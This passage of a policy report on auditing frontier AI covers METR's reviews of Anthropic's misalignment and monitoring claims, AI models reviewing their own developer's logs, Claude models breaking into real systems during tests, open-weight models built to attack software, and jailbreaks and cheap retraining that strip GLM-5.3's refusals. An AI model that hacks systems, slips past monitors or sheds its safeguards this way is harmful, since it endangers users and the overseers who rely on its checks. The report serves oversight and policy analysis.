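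In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 12 tests are enough to show that it can usually do this. Showing that a model rarely fails takes far more tests, and even 10,000 without a failure can't rule out 30,000 failures over a much larger number of uses.

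The test conditions favoured the model. Nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The institute also ran the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, which required OpenAI's cooperation because customers can't switch them off. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed, but not to how easily they would fail.

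Publishing the test results made them useful to people without access to the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Most European agencies were in a worse position in April, when they had to judge Claude Mythos Preview without testing it. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before the institute published its report.

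### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews parts of them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

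METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. The review was useful even though the conclusion stayed the same, because it corrected an error and exposed a weak argument.

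The August report also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it was wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

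The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the quality of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that this way of assessing risk would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

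METR's conclusion of "low risk" depends on limited capabilities, so it may not last long when capabilities are growing quickly. METR's reasoning doesn't support extending the conclusion to next year's model, though a hospital that read only the conclusion in October might reasonably expect it to apply.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than even a careful outside reader would have concluded from the public evidence.

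### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR had far more access for its next assessment, of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

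Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised them. Their main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

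METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but was very uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for the training run.

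The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

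That difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

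Outsiders can't properly check METR's central estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

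Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Partway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, and the public still has only Anthropic's own account of the split.

Audits can involve less secrecy than this. In the spring pilot with four companies, METR reported that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted in the text. But that pilot dealt with the risk of AI agents getting out of control inside the companies. Information about how fast research is moving, and why, is probably more valuable to a competitor.

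### What companies publish themselves

Most buyers will never commission an audit and depend on what providers choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of a yearly comparison, scores 13 developers on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored highest, at 95.

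Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14 on a transparency index, among the lowest scores in its history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, neither company shares any information about its training data, the risks of its models or what it does to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

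Part of the fall in the average may reflect changes to the index rather than to the companies. The 2025 edition added new questions and included developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores also depend partly on who prepared each company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports about themselves, while the researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The researchers scored OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but newer models have long since replaced both.

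Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than those that also sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before signing a contract. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. Since a company could score well with an unsafe model or badly with a safe one, determining whether a model is safe still requires an auditor.

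### Reasons for secrecy

Providers limit what outsiders see for three main reasons. Someone could steal the weights or other sensitive material from an auditor, attackers could use published details of dangerous abilities, and competitors could copy valuable methods.

Every extra organisation that holds a copy of a frontier model's weights is another place where they could be stolen, and METR has already had two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May other attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

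However, auditors can study a model without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues suggested that they could work in secure facilities or through systems that let them run experiments on the weights without downloading them. METR took the same approach inside Anthropic, where it had access to documents and staff. This removes much of the risk of theft, but an auditor could still reveal sensitive information by publishing it.

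The danger of misuse justifies temporarily withholding some information, such as details of an unfixed security flaw, but not everything about a dangerous model. For example, the UK institute published GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, which helps defenders decide how urgently to act and gives attackers little practical help.

Anthropic said the redactions in METR's November assessment were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Keeping research methods from rivals may make everyone safer if faster AI research is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction.

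Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra points out that the science of keeping AI under control is young, and auditors have no agreed standard to check a company against. Experts who see the same evidence may well judge it differently, so an auditor's verdict is worth much less without the evidence behind it.

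Cotra also argues that competitors need this information for safety. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's monitoring and training mainly from what they publish. If auditors have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which auditors are thorough and which are lenient. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation.

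Her argument works better for safety methods than for research methods. Describing in detail how a company catches misbehaving agents would help its rivals be safer, but explaining why its training became more efficient would mostly help them go faster. Delaying publication could help with research methods. Anthropic could publish a fingerprint of the redacted evidence now, as it does for unfixed software flaws, and release the evidence itself once it was too old to be worth copying. Other researchers could then judge whether METR interpreted it well.

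### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic's conditions for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and its *Updates* page reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could fund its work without Anthropic's goodwill. But according to METR's home page, several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give it model access and free tokens.

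METR's access to companies depends on the companies' goodwill, and it acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some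 of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

In its October and November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence, disclosed the redactions and pointed out that the public had received a more reassuring account of research speed than the private report supported. An auditor who mainly wanted to please the company would have left these things out. But METR could not restore the check on compute that Anthropic dropped, order Anthropic to publish the evidence, or delay a release.

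Ordinary companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so that alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But the law requires large companies to have their accounts audited and sets rules on who may do it. What auditors of frontier models can do without the provider's agreement depends on laws that compel access. Public funding alone doesn't solve this problem, since the government-funded UK institute also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

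A company could also pick whichever auditor asks the easiest questions. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several auditors helps expose a lenient one only if they examine the same parts of the company and publish separately, so that their findings can be compared.

### Auditing a model with the same company's model

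Auditors increasingly have more material than people can read. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per record, that review would take one person more than 400 working years.

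METR also used Claude to audit Claude, though on a smaller scale, with most of the tokens Anthropic gave it going to data analysis. This is convenient because the records are confidential and Anthropic already runs the model on its own machines. But the reviewing model might accept the same bad excuse for misconduct that the model under review did, or might itself be misaligned in the way the auditor is looking for. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't count as an independent opinion.

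Auditors can test the reviewing model without trusting it. They could add 200 records of known misconduct to the pile and count how many it flags. They could also read a random sample of the records it cleared. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% were bad, which in 9.2 million records could still mean up to about 9,200 missed cases. Planted cases are better for measuring how often the model misses familiar kinds of misconduct, but they can't test for kinds the auditors haven't thought of.

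A rival company's model would be less likely to share Claude's weaknesses, but Anthropic would have to let the auditor send confidential records to a competitor. The auditor could avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own machines or Anthropic's, if a somewhat less capable model were good enough. Even this may get harder, because several properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

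The main mistake in Anthropic's search was in choosing which records to search, so a better reviewing model would not have prevented it. The first scan, in July, covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records in which Claude had also had access to the internet. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering records to share with METR, and found in it a fourth incident that had happened in January.

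## Open-weight models as an alternative

Auditors can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. About three weeks later, CAISI, a US government testing centre, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and reported mixed results on safeguards. By contrast, most European cybersecurity agencies had no way to test Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

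### What an organisation gains by holding the weights

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas the provider of a closed model can update it overnight, which puts earlier audits out of date. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file to confirm that it has exactly the version the auditors tested. Neither faulty updates nor improvements reach the hospital's copy unless someone there installs them.

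Holding the weights also gives the hospital more control over the model. If the model keeps missing a certain kind of bleed in head scans, the hospital can hire anyone with the right skills to retrain it, without waiting for the provider. Fortune (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, adapted a model in this way, building its own from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and giving it document-review work that Claude used to do.

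Open-weight models are most useful as a fallback, because nobody can withdraw a copy that an organisation already holds. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June would not delete a model from a hospital's own machines. A government can still ban its use, however. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

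An organisation can get some of this protection without owning the machines. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on an American service provider's computers, without Alibaba's involvement. If that host raised its prices or failed, Airbnb could move the same model to another host. A hospital that changed hosts this way would avoid most of the work of testing a new model. It would still need to check that the new host ran the same file, since some hosts compress models to save memory.

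Open-weight models do not make people better at checking the answers. Radiologists who can no longer read scans unaided will miss the same errors whether the model is open or closed. Organizations that run an open-weight model themselves also take on new duties. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing, much of which the provider handles for a closed model.

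### What the weights don't reveal

Developers of open-weight models usually don't release their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A few developers do publish their data and code, including the research institute Ai2 and the company Hugging Face (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, lecture, 2026), as well as a Swiss public consortium (Mozilla, 2026). Without the data, an auditor can't easily tell whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch.

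A model's weights are hard to interpret because a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and none is labeled with a behavior such as "prefers insecure code". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. Someone may have trained the models to do this, or it may be an accident of the training data. Researchers who have the weights can repeat the test as often as they like, but someone first has to think of combining a coding task with a political topic.

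Customers may not know which model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its programming tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anyone could inspect Moonshot's weights, but Cursor customers had no reason to do so.

Open-weight models need the same chips as closed ones. A country with its own copy of a good model still has to buy chips, mostly from Nvidia, or rent them from a cloud company.

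### How far behind the best open-weight models are

The usual way to measure the gap is in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

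This lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If a new open-weight leader arrived every 90 days, each 64 days behind on arrival, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days. The lag at release therefore understates the average lag. It also hasn't fallen steadily. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

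Other measurements give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) calculated this lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them four to seven months behind (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch's later figure is at the top of the institute's newer range, but the two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

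The choice of test matters in general comparisons too. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap between open and closed models on Epoch's own index about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train a model towards a public test, sometimes by accident because its questions have spread across the internet. An organisation with unusual work may find the secret tests a better guide.

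| Measured by | Ability | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | Best open-weight models | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, secret tests | Best open-weight models | 8–10 months |
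| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models are even further behind the companies' best unreleased models. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before it released one, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind Anthropic instead of three. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, but nobody outside Moonshot can use them as a fallback.

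For much everyday work, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Mozilla concludes that both open-weight and closed models can do software tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and the programmers who lost Fable 5 in June went back to an older model without a measurable drop in output. The lag matters more to a government that wants to check a company's newest model, or to find the flaws in its own software before someone with that model does. If models improve faster, a three-month lag will also mean a larger difference in ability.

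### What it costs to run one

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Operators often store each parameter, or weight, in half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up 500 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the text the model is working on. Raschka's catalogue of models lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, so it would take up 550 GB and leave 90 GB. The server could run Ergo, but the smaller remainder would limit how many people could use it at once.

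Some open-weight models are much larger. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at half a byte each. Each of these servers has 640 GB of memory, so Kimi K3 needs three.

The people who look after the servers may well cost more than the servers. Suppose a server costs $300,000, lasts four years and uses $25,000 of electricity and space a year, for a total of $100,000 a year. A hospital that wants Ergo as a fallback needs two servers in case one breaks, for $200,000 a year. If it also wants someone on duty all 168 hours of the week, it needs about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $150,000 each, they cost $750,000, bringing the total to $950,000 a year. With Kimi K3, which is about two and a half times as large, the hospital would need six servers, but the total would rise by only 42%, to $1.35 million.

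A fallback costs nearly as much idle as in use, so a hospital has good reason to look for a cheaper one. It could do without night staff and accept a slower response. It could also use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less. Another option is to share a fallback with other hospitals. If ten could manage with the same two servers and five staff, each would pay $95,000 a year, but a single breakdown or bad configuration could leave all ten without their fallback.

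### Who uses Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have started to build on them. The Republican chairmen of two US House committees spent seven months investigating three of these companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They published their report on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Airbnb told them that one Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to substantial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in running costs.

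Other evidence on adoption seems to conflict. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, by the committees' count, and open-weight models now handle most of OpenRouter's tokens. Yet few of the American businesses in Ramp's data pay for a service of that kind, partly because a business can use an open-weight model without paying its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, so data on payments to those developers would not reveal their use. Ramp's data also can't show how many businesses run a downloaded model or use a product that contains one. Download counts, on the other hand, can overstate use, because one engineer can download a model many times and never use it.

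The chairmen compare these models to the telephone network equipment of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They think Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support to make other countries dependent, and that terms are already tightening. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The chairmen also think an AI model could be harder to remove than a radio mast, because a company can download the model, alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

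The companies' answer is mostly about price and quality. When Thomson Reuters moved its document review off Claude, its technology chief, Joel Hron, argued that companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results. The chairmen concede that American developers have not offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility, and one of their main recommendations is a national effort to build American open-weight models. Amazon published Ergo's weights eleven days after the report came out.

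DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from the models in most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has skilled engineers and an interest in reassuring Congress, so a hospital or small town might take longer. Still, replacing a model file is easier than replacing equipment on thousands of masts. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

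Their point about tracing is stronger, as Cursor's customers found out. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can see what they depend on. Such a list would be just as useful for American models. A hospital that buys scanning software from one company and record-keeping software from another would learn whether both products would stop working if Anthropic's models became unavailable.

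The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery expects companies to ignore security in favour of a lower initial price unless somebody stops them. A ban would remove a real risk, but it would also take away the best open-weight fallback from the organisations that most need one. Until Ergo or something like it has been shown to work in practice, many of them would have only closed American models to use.

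### The case against publishing weights

The permanence of an open-weight model makes it a good fallback but also makes its release hard to correct. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could train a new filter and apply it to every customer. Z.ai can't do that for copies of GLM-5.3 that other people have downloaded.

GLM-5.3 is the main example in this dispute because it is very good at attacking software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the House committees also cite an assessment in which retraining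 the model to comply cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

Epoch tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code carefully can work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. In one attack, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker take files from the visitor's computer.

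Some real attacks have also involved open-weight models. Several of South Korea's largest banks suffered breaches within a few days in late September and early October. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These reports don't show that the attacks depended on the model being open, because a determined attacker might have succeeded by bypassing a closed model's filters, or without AI.

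Nathan Lambert, who studies and advocates open models, argued in early autumn that their cyber risks had been exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. Serious flaws in widely used software then emerged in a wave that people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since an attacker with a Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page containing it.

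A rise in reported flaws is hard to interpret, because it could mean that defenders are finding and reporting more of them or that more attackers are being caught using them. Better evidence would be a count of successful attacks in which investigators identified the model, with an estimate of how many the attackers could have carried out without it, but nobody seems to have published one.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for organisations that a closed provider has refused or hasn't considered, such as the European agencies that couldn't get Mythos. A national agency can run GLM-5.3 on confidential code without sending it to another company. But attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to fix the flaws they find and get the fixes to users.

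Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open-weight models have made it largely pointless to withhold closed ones. This is more convincing for older models than for new ones, because a delay of several months gives defenders time to prepare even if it can't keep an ability secret forever. Anthropic's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Most organisations take much longer than two weeks to update their software.

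A smaller gap between open and closed models gives a hospital or a tax office a better fallback, but it also gives everybody less warning before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone with a server. This conflict is much weaker for models that read scans or summarise letters than for models that excel at breaking into networks. A developer could publish the weights of the first kind and delay or restrict the release of the second, although general-purpose models increasingly have both kinds of ability.

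### From three American providers to a few Chinese ones

An organisation that replaces Claude with Qwen becomes less dependent on any single company for the work it does today. It has its own copy of the weights and can choose among hosts, and neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch the model off. But it still depends on someone else for the next version. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights now and nobody else overtook them, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 93 + 365 = 458 days (about 15 months) behind in a year's time. A bank could perhaps still use it to sort customer letters, but could not safely rely on it to find flaws in the bank's systems if attackers had a newer model.

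There are also fewer suppliers than the number of models suggests. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes many developers but very concentrated use. Most of the leading developers are subject to Chinese law, so switching to them from American providers replaces the risk of an order from Washington with the risk of one from Beijing, though the Chinese order would stop only future models.

Keeping both a closed model and an open-weight one gives better protection. A French tax office that uses Claude and has a tested copy of Qwen on French servers would have to fall back on its staff only if it lost both at once, and the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to coordinate. Airbnb already works in roughly this way. It uses 13 AI models, including Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute, but this protects it against losing Qwen only if one of the other twelve could replace Qwen.

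Two models from rival countries may also be less independent than they look. US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers trained their models on huge numbers of answers from American models. If so, a Chinese model may have picked up some of Claude's or GPT's mistakes, and the tax office that asked Qwen to check Claude's work would catch fewer errors than it expected. The office could measure this overlap by giving both models the same few hundred old cases with known answers and counting how often they made the same mistake.

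## Public institutions, legal powers and public models

A French tax office that switches from Claude to Qwen still can't make either company explain how it trained its model. A government can hire experts to test models, pass laws that force companies to cooperate, or pay for models and computers of its own. Several governments have tried each of these, with quite different results.

### Government inspectors

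Britain's AI Security Institute has the longest public record of testing. Its parent department reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, has over 100 technical staff, and has access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). The institute also offers Inspect, its software for testing models, for free. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how an institute team got around the safeguards on the newest ChatGPT in about six hours, then shared the method with OpenAI so it could fix the problem. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

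All of this depends on the companies' consent. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their best models. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

The AI Security Institute hires many of its experts from the firms it examines. An early institute page, from when it had just over 30 technical staff, lists senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them. People who have built these systems know where to look for problems, but some may hope to return to those firms. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, at considerable personal cost. That removed one conflict of interest, but rules on when staff must sell shares can't do much about the conflict created by a researcher's future job prospects.

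Pay makes it hard to recruit anyone else. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work at the institute. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than the institute's annual budget. That budget is about $80 million, judging by ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of it. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

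The same budget put £100 million into a national lab for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the lab with up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), so the two companies could supply two thirds of its total funding and resources. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to inspect the companies, but a minister who wanted to be hard on OpenAI would now also risk losing the company's support for the lab.

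Even so, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing how uncertain this was (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute has some reason to sound worried, since its funding grows with public concern, but METR, which doesn't depend on the British government, had found the evidence for safety similarly thin in October.

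The American centre is in much worse shape. It has changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it on an acting basis. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

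Congress may establish the centre in law. A House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre's work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

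The European Union's AI Office has more staff than either, but only 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has published far less testing than the British institute, but it has a legal advantage.

### What the EU's AI Act can compel

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and restrict the model's sale in Europe. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

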